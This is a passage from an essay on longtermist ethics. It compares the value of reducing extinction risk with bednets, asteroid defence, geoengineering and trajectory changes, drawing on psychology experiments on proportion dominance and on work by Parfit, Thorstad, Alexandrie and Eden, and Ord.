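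If Ann chooses the life at 0, it will be over when Ben decides, so he will ignore it and add the one person at 6. For Ann, the average is then 3. If she chooses the life at −1, Ben has to include it, and he will add the three people at 5, because the average is then 3.5 rather than 2.5. So Ann chooses the life at −1. Both of them would have preferred the life at 0 followed by the three people at 5 to this outcome.

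### Judging lives by proportion

Few people who find a gain negligible because it is a tiny share of the whole are average utilitarians or have a theory of bounded value in mind. Experiments suggest a simpler explanation. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people to evaluate ways of saving lives that differed in how many others were in danger. The researchers expected people to respond to deaths somewhat as they respond to brightness, noticing a given change more easily against a dim background. Cutting a death toll from 2,000 to 1,000 would then seem more valuable than cutting one from 99,000 to 98,000.

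In their first study, 54 students played a government official choosing among four programmes. Two would provide clean water for Rwandan refugees with cholera. Each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students compared each refugee programme with a transport or employment programme, on a scale from −6 to +6. The small-camp programme scored 0.45 on average and the large-camp programme −0.20. When the researchers asked directly, 44% of the students said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% favoured the larger one.

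The second study, with 162 students, gave the proportions explicitly. An aircraft carrying water-purification equipment could keep about 1,500 people alive each day. In a small camp it would raise the share of the need for water that was met from 5% to 50%, or from 50% to 95%. In a large camp it would raise the share from 5% to 7%, or from 93% to 95%. Students rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 in the small camps and 4.54 in the large ones, and they chose to send the aircraft 93% and 59% of the time. (These figures leave out the 17% of students who wrongly believed that it would save substantially more lives in a small camp.)

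Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues argue that reasonable worries about riots over scarce water, or repeated infection, in large camps do not explain why students preferred small ones. Such worries should have counted most against large camps where hardly anyone had clean water yet, but students marked down the large camps just as much when 93% of the need was already met.

In a third study, 165 students stated how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve $10 million. They did this for three diseases, which killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. About 65% of the students required more lives saved for the deadlier diseases, and the median answers in this group were 9,000, 60,000 and 100,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, with a median of only 100. When the students later saw side by side how many lives each treatment would save, far more of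 them based their judgments on those figures.

A large replication supports only part of this. *Numbing or sensitization?* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated the first two studies with 4,799 participants in all. The second study replicated twice, but the first failed to replicate three times, and participants instead tended to favour the larger camp. One difference is that the second study states what percentage of the need the aid would meet, while the first gives only the size of the camp. The size of the total need may therefore matter less than seeing the benefit expressed as a small percentage. Bartels (2006) describes evidence that both the number and the proportion of people saved influence preferences.

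Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues think that in most circumstances "a life is a life", and that the number of people left unsaved should not affect the value of saving the others. The cancellation argument leads to the same conclusion. If a water programme saves 4,500 people, the other 245,500 people in the camp are there whether or not the programme runs, so they should not affect how its benefit is judged.

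None of this refutes an independent argument that the gain is small, such as Grilo's claim that rescued worlds have poor prospects, which concerns the size of G itself. But his comparison of one year with 10^−35 seconds of a human life presents the gain as a minute proportion of a whole, the format in which the effect replicated. A reader's sense that such an instant cannot matter is therefore weak evidence that the gain doesn't matter. The same people may also have little feeling for the difference between 10^16 and 10^30 lives, so the experiments give no reason to trust an enthusiastic reaction to the size of the future.

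### Small chances, small effects and what remains of the intuition

Derek Parfit discussed several related errors in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on mistakes in "moral mathematics", a phrase Thorstad later borrowed for his own paper. One error is to credit people with a share of a total instead of the difference they make. In Parfit's example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by using their combined weight to raise a lift. One of the four could instead save ten other people single-handedly, and a fifth person would take the empty place. Leaving would save ten more people, because the miners would be saved either way. Dividing the hundred by four makes staying seem better, because it credits each rescuer with 25 lives.

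Parfit also warns against ignoring small chances when they affect very many people or recur very many times. If nuclear reactor designers ignored every one-in-a-million chance that a component would fail disastrously on a given day, a catastrophe would follow fairly soon, because there are many components, many reactors and many days.

To warn against dismissing small effects, he imagines a thousand wounded men dying of thirst in a desert and a thousand helpers, each with a pint of water. The helpers can pour their water into a cart that will share it among all the men. One helper's pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, which he would never notice. If every helper reasons that so small an effect cannot matter, the men get nothing.

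Reductions in extinction risk can add up in the same way. On the Simple Model, ten thousand of the 53-minute actions, each removing a different ten-thousandth of the same year's risk, would together remove all of that risk and be worth a full year. If each action is negligible because it adds only one part in 4.5 million to the value of the future, it is hard to explain why the full year matters. But Parfit's examples do not show that each contribution is worth the time and resources it takes. If a pint of water took a month to carry to the cart, it might do more good elsewhere.

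Even when a gain is a tiny share of the future's expected value, the share is worth knowing because it shows how small a side effect could outweigh the gain. An action that raises the expected value of the future by one part in 4.5 million does more harm than good if it also makes every later year worse by one part in four million. An action that halves the risk for five years, and so adds 0.56%, could still do more good than harm with side effects thousands of times larger. This comparison depends only on proportions, so the size of the future does not affect it.

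Nobody could measure a change of one part in four million in the quality of civilisation a thousand years from now. If unforeseen side effects are as likely to help as to harm, and by as much, they cancel in expectation and leave the expected gain unchanged. But sometimes there is a specific reason to expect a lasting harm, such as when a safety rule would slightly but permanently slow medical research. Someone who defends the action because even a small fraction of a vast future is worth a great deal cannot dismiss such a harm as too small a fraction to matter.

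## How the gain compares with other uses of the same effort

If only the differences between options matter, whether a gain is worth having depends on what the same money and work could achieve elsewhere. We can compare the two by converting years of the present world into quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), or years of life in full health.

### From years of the world to years of life

Muñoz Morán counts a year of the present world as about eight billion people with 0.85 QALYs each, or 6.8 billion QALYs. The smallest gain in his table of scenarios, 0.0001 years from removing one ten-thousandth of a single year's risk, is therefore about 680,000 QALYs.

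Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, cite a 2022 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that distributing antimalarial bednets saves a life for about $5,000. If each person saved gains fifty healthy years, a QALY costs $100, which is also roughly the price Thorstad and Tarsney assume for good health programmes. On Muñoz Morán's least favourable assumptions, the action is worth 680,000 QALYs, so it does more good per dollar than bednets if it costs less than $68 million. On his most favourable assumptions, it is worth 10,900 years, and the break-even cost is about $7 quadrillion, or 77 times the world's yearly output.

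Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* compares a one-trillionth reduction in risk with lifting several people out of poverty. A century of the present world is 680 billion QALYs, so that reduction is worth 0.68 QALYs, or about eight months of healthy life. The paper does not give the cost of either option. Even if helping the poor does more good in total, reducing the risk would be the better buy if it cost one dollar. At $100 per QALY, its break-even price is $68.

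If a trillion such actions together removed all of this century's extinction risk, they would be worth $68 trillion, less than one year of world output. But bednet programmes could never use that much money, so anyone spending trillions would have to compare reducing the risk with less effective ways of helping people, and could reasonably pay more to reduce it.

### Dollars per 0.01% of risk

The next step is to estimate the cost of reducing the risk. In *Costs of extinction risk mitigation*, an undated page from the AI research group AI Impacts, Michael Wulfsohn uses economic data from 2014 to estimate the cost of each absolute reduction of 0.01 percentage points in extinction risk. His estimates range from $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion a year.

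He bases them on three examples:

- Tracking asteroids and testing ways to deflect them would cost about $250 million a year. An asteroid large enough to kill everyone hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and he assumes that the programme would remove half of that risk.
- Cutting greenhouse gas emissions enough to keep concentrations at 500 parts per million instead of 700 would cost $1.2 trillion to $3.1 trillion a year. He starts from another group's guess that climate change has a 0.01% chance of causing something close to extinction, and assumes that the cuts would remove most of it.
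- Geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the climate, would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year. He assumes that it would remove as much risk as the emission cuts.

Wulfsohn then scales each cost to match a reduction of 0.01%. The costs recur every year from 2015 to 2100, but the 0.01% is the total reduction over all 86 years. Without discounting, the full cost is therefore about $95 billion to $980 billion for geoengineering, $5 trillion for asteroid defence and $110 trillion to $300 trillion for emission cuts.

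The benefit depends on how long humanity can expect to last afterwards. As on the Simple Model, removing 0.01 percentage points of this century's risk is worth 0.0001 × v/r, where r is now the risk in each later century. Treating Wulfsohn's 86 years as a century gives these costs per QALY:

| | Later risk 20% a century | 1% a century | 0.01% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs gained by removing 0.01 percentage points | 340 million | 6.8 billion | 680 billion |
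| Geoengineering | $280 to $2,900 | $14 to $140 | $0.14 to $1.40 |
| Asteroid defence | $15,000 | $730 | $7 |
| Emission cuts | $330,000 to $890,000 | $16,000 to $44,000 | $160 to $440 |

If the later risk is 20%, bednets cost less per QALY than anything in the table. If it is 0.01%, only emission cuts cost more than $100 per QALY. The cost of removing the risk varies about 3,000-fold between rows, and the value of removing it varies 2,000-fold between columns.

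We cannot tell from the price per 0.01% of risk alone whether a reduction is worth buying. When Thorstad recalculated the biosecurity estimates, the cost per year of life rose by a factor of up to 2,000, even though the money spent and the risk removed this century stayed the same. The price does help compare two ways of reducing the same century's risk, if both leave survivors with the same prospects.

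The comparison can mislead even then. The $5 trillion for asteroid defence is hypothetical, because the entire asteroid risk up to 2100 is less than a hundredth of 0.01%. Wulfsohn also attributes the whole cost of each programme to preventing extinction. Emission cuts would also prevent many lesser harms, which alone might justify most of their cost, and tracking asteroids also protects cities from much smaller impacts.

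Wulfsohn's estimates are for complete programmes, including the last and least productive spending. The first million dollars spent on a neglected danger may remove far more risk per dollar. Some precautions save money. Nuclear disarmament, for example, would reduce spending on weapons. But geoengineering carries dangers of its own, which his figures do not subtract. He considers his numbers too rough to show which danger is cheapest to reduce.

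### The benefit to people alive now

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments already have a good case for preventing catastrophes under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even if they refuse to base their budgets on people who may live a million years from now. They think democratic governments cannot use the argument from the far future to guide policy, because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices.

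Reducing extinction risk has value even if we count only people alive now. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* roughly estimates that if everyone died tomorrow, 7.6 billion people would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years of life in total. Reducing an immediate extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points would therefore save about 25 million years of life in expectation.

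At $100 per year of life, the reduction is worth $2.5 billion, far less than any of Wulfsohn's totals. A donor who considers only present people should therefore prefer bednets to all three of his programmes. But governments spend much more than $100 to give their own citizens another year of life. If they were willing to pay $50,000, the reduction would be worth about $1.2 trillion to the whole world, which is more than the high estimate for geoengineering but less than the price of asteroid defence.

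A country with 5% of the world's population would gain only about $62 billion of that, less than even the low estimate for geoengineering. Paying for the reduction would be worthwhile for governments together, but not for any one such country alone. All these amounts would be smaller if the danger were spread over the century, because many people alive today would die of other causes before the catastrophe.

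In this kind of analysis, extinction has no special status, so a disaster that kills 10% of humanity is about a tenth as bad as one that kills everyone. People who care about the far future usually think the difference is much greater, because survivors of the smaller disaster could rebuild. Whether they would depends partly on how many children they would have.

### Disasters that humanity survives

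Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than that between peace and the less deadly war, because only extinction prevents all later generations from existing. Alexandrie and Eden, whose paper became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025, accept his ethical assumptions and grant that most lives will probably be in the far future.

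They question an assumption they call Recovery, that any change in population short of extinction is temporary. If a war killed half of humanity and the population never returned to the level it would otherwise have reached, the war might also prevent half of all future lives.

To compare disasters, they use a *long-term value ratio*, which is the percentage of all present and future lives that a disaster would destroy, divided by the percentage of present lives it would destroy. For extinction, this is 100/100, or 1. A disaster that destroyed 10% of present lives but only 1% of all present and future lives would have a ratio of 0.1.

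A higher ratio means that a philanthropist's money does more good, given an assumption about how governments spend theirs. Suppose that an extra dollar lowers the probability of disaster i by cᵢ, and that the disaster would destroy a share uᵢ of present lives and a share wᵢ of all lives. Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments care only about present lives and have divided their budgets in the best way for saving them. The last dollar then saves as many present lives whichever danger it goes to, so cᵢ × uᵢ is the same number, λ, for every disaster. For a philanthropist who gives equal weight to future people, the benefit of one more dollar is

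cᵢ × wᵢ = λ × wᵢ/uᵢ

and wᵢ/uᵢ is the long-term value ratio.

The ratio depends on how survivors choose the number of children they have. If social norms fix family size, a disaster that kills half the population leaves every later generation half as large, and the ratio is 1. Preventing that disaster is as cost-effective as preventing extinction in this case.

In a Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. Survivors have more land each, become richer and have more children until the population recovers. The ratio is below 1, and it approaches zero if humanity lasts long after the recovery.

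In the Barro–Becker model, which economists often use to study modern birth rates, resources have no fixed limit, and parents weigh the cost of children against other spending. When a disaster kills people but leaves factories standing, each surviving worker has more equipment and wages rise. (Living standards for ordinary people seem to have risen after the Black Death.) Higher income makes children easier to afford, but higher wages also mean that parents give up more pay for each hour they spend raising them.

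When Alexandrie and Eden put standard values into this model, the population partly recovers from disasters that kill less than about 13% of people. After deadlier ones it shrinks further, and the ratio is highest for a disaster that kills about 35%. They warn readers to conclude only that ratios above 1 are possible. (Alexandrie, in a forum summary of the chapter, accidentally reverses the rule and says that recovery puts the ratio above 1.)

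The argument is stronger for disasters that destroy people and capital in the same proportion. If a nuclear war killed half of all people and destroyed half of all factories, each survivor would have as much equipment as before. Wages would not change, so in the economic models survivors would have no reason to have more or fewer children. The population would stay at half of what it would otherwise have been, and the ratio would be 1. In a Malthusian world, this would also require the permanent loss of half the natural resources. The result doesn't depend on how large the future is. Even if birth rates were so low that the population shrank in every generation, the war would still halve the size of each generation.

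### Bednets and capital

To show that a lasting increase in population might be affordable, Alexandrie and Eden imagine a programme that saves lives with bednets and gives each person saved an average share of the world's capital. The world's capital produces about $4,000 of income per person a year, and they assume that it earns 10% a year before depreciation, so an average share is worth $40,000. Bednets add $5,000 per life saved, which brings the total to $45,000.

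Spending $100 on the bednet programme saves about 0.0022 of a life, which raises the population of eight billion by less than three parts in ten trillion. If that proportional increase lasts for ever and the future holds 10^24 lives, the gain is 2.75 × 10^11 lives. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $100 spent on biosecurity would save 2 × 10^8 lives, and $100 spent on detecting asteroids would save 300,000. On these figures, the bednet programme seems to do over 1,000 times as much good as biosecurity.

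The factor of 10^24 appears in both estimates and cancels when we compare them, so the comparison depends on what each programme costs for a given share of the future. At $45,000 per life, the bednet programme would cost $36 billion to increase the population permanently by 0.01%. Greaves and MacAskill's biosecurity figure implies a cost of about $50 trillion for the same share. Removing 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk adds a similar share, and Wulfsohn's lowest figure for that is $95 billion, less than three times the cost of the bednet programme. The bednet programme's thousandfold advantage therefore comes largely from comparing it with an expensive way of reducing risk.

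The increase in population would also have to last. Estimates as large as 10^24 lives usually assume that people settle space and multiply until they use all the resources there. Resources limit the eventual size of such a Malthusian population, so one more person today would not change it. The calculation therefore combines a share from a model in which resources never limit the population with a total that probably depends on resources being the limit.

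Alexandrie and Eden say readers should not take the estimate literally, and they doubt the Barro–Becker model will hold indefinitely. They think their challenge is most serious if birth rates remain low or extinction risk remains high, since in both cases the population is unlikely to reach the limits of its resources. They argue that even in a Malthusian world, actions other than preventing extinction could have lasting effects. If farmland limits the population, preventing the permanent loss of 1% of farmland preserves 1% of all future people.

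The assumption that governments have already balanced their spending is also doubtful. Many people who worry about extinction believe that governments badly neglect it. If they are right, an extra dollar spent on preventing extinction may save more present lives than a dollar spent on smaller disasters, and preventing extinction could be the better choice even where the ratios are equal.

A reader of the chapter raises a different problem in a forum post with the same title, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* The same pandemic programme makes mild epidemics, catastrophic ones and extinction all less likely, so nobody can fund protection against disasters of only one size. The reader thinks this narrows the differences between programmes without reversing their order. That seems right, and smaller differences make it harder to show either that preventing extinction is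 uniquely cost-effective or that something else is better.

### Ranking changes that last

The size of the future cancels out when we compare two actions that each increase it by a fixed share. The proportional gain is therefore very useful for choosing between long-run projects, but it isn't enough to determine whether either project is better than distributing bednets.

In a 2003 article, Bostrom compared lowering existential risk with speeding up technological progress. Delay wastes energy from stars that a mature civilisation could use. But he concluded that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Stars will last for billions of years, and ten million years is only 1% of one billion.

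The length of the future still affects this comparison, because a year's delay is a smaller share of a longer future. If a mature civilisation could expect to last a million years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10,000 years. If it could expect to last only 500 years, as humanity can after surviving a century on the Simple Model with a 20% risk, the same reduction would be worth a delay of five years.

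Each year of delay also loses a fixed share of the future, because the universe is expanding and some galaxies move permanently out of reach. Alexandrie and Eden cite Ord's estimate that the yearly loss is 0.00000002% of the reachable universe. At that rate, losing 1% would take 50 million years.

These comparisons favour safety overwhelmingly if one percentage point of risk and one year of delay are about equally hard to change. Alexandrie and Eden point out in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* that Bostrom does not estimate how much a given amount of money would reduce the risk or the delay.

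In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord extends the comparison to other lasting changes. He treats the value of the future as its length multiplied by the average value of a year, and works out how much each kind of change adds. For an example, suppose that humanity lasts a million years if it survives the present danger, and that yearly value soon rises to 1,000 times its present level and stays there. Ord's formulas then give:

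| Lasting change | Share added to the value of the future |
|---|---|
| Raise the chance of surviving the present danger from 80% to 81% | 1.25% |
| Make every later year 1% better | 1% |
| Make every later year better by 1% of a present year's value | 0.001% |
| Reach every stage one year earlier, with the end date fixed | 0.0001% |
| Reach every stage one year earlier, including the end | −0.0000001% |
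| Go through every stage 1% faster, with the end date fixed | About 0 |
| Go through every stage 1% faster, including the end | −1% |

If the future were twice as long, the share from reaching every stage a year earlier with a fixed end date would halve. The two largest shares, from improving survival and from making every year better by a fixed proportion, would stay the same. If later years were twice as valuable, the share from improving each year by a fixed amount would halve. So the case for the two largest improvements becomes stronger relative to the other two as the future gets larger.

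Speeding up progress by a year adds about as much value as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord thinks improving survival is much easier, since advancing all of civilisation by a year might take as much effort as everyone alive working for a year. World output is about $96 trillion a year, while on Wulfsohn's estimates for geoengineering, a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk would cost about $1 billion to $10 billion.

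Whether faster progress helps depends on what ends the future. If the end comes at a fixed date, for example when the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, reaching every stage a year earlier replaces one year at the present level with an extra year at the final level. But if a dangerous technology eventually destroys humanity, faster progress may bring that technology forward. Humanity then loses a year at the present level without gaining one at the final level. Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that not knowing which of these is true undermines the usual case for progress. He suggests either learning more about how progress affects extinction or choosing which kinds of progress to advance first.

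Going through every stage 1% faster adds almost nothing in the example because value is constant for nearly the whole million years. If value instead rose steadily until a fixed end date, the same change would add about 1%, nearly as much as the improvement in survival.

Making every later year better would also be comparable in value to work on survival, but it is hard to find an improvement that nobody else would make later. Ord notes that farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably brought progress forward without permanently speeding it up. Improving people's values might have a lasting effect if some generation's values became fixed for good. Preventing extinction more easily has a lasting effect, because nobody can undo an extinction.

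In *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, his reply to Ord, MacAskill objects to including existential risk as a single item in such a comparison. An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, so a 20% existential risk does not imply an 80% chance of survival. He prefers to distinguish between making civilisation last longer and making its average year better. Preventing a permanent tyranny, for example, might not change how long humanity lasts, but it could greatly improve every year. If life under the tyranny were worth a tenth as much as life without it, removing one percentage point of the risk of tyranny would add 90% as much value as removing one percentage point of extinction risk.
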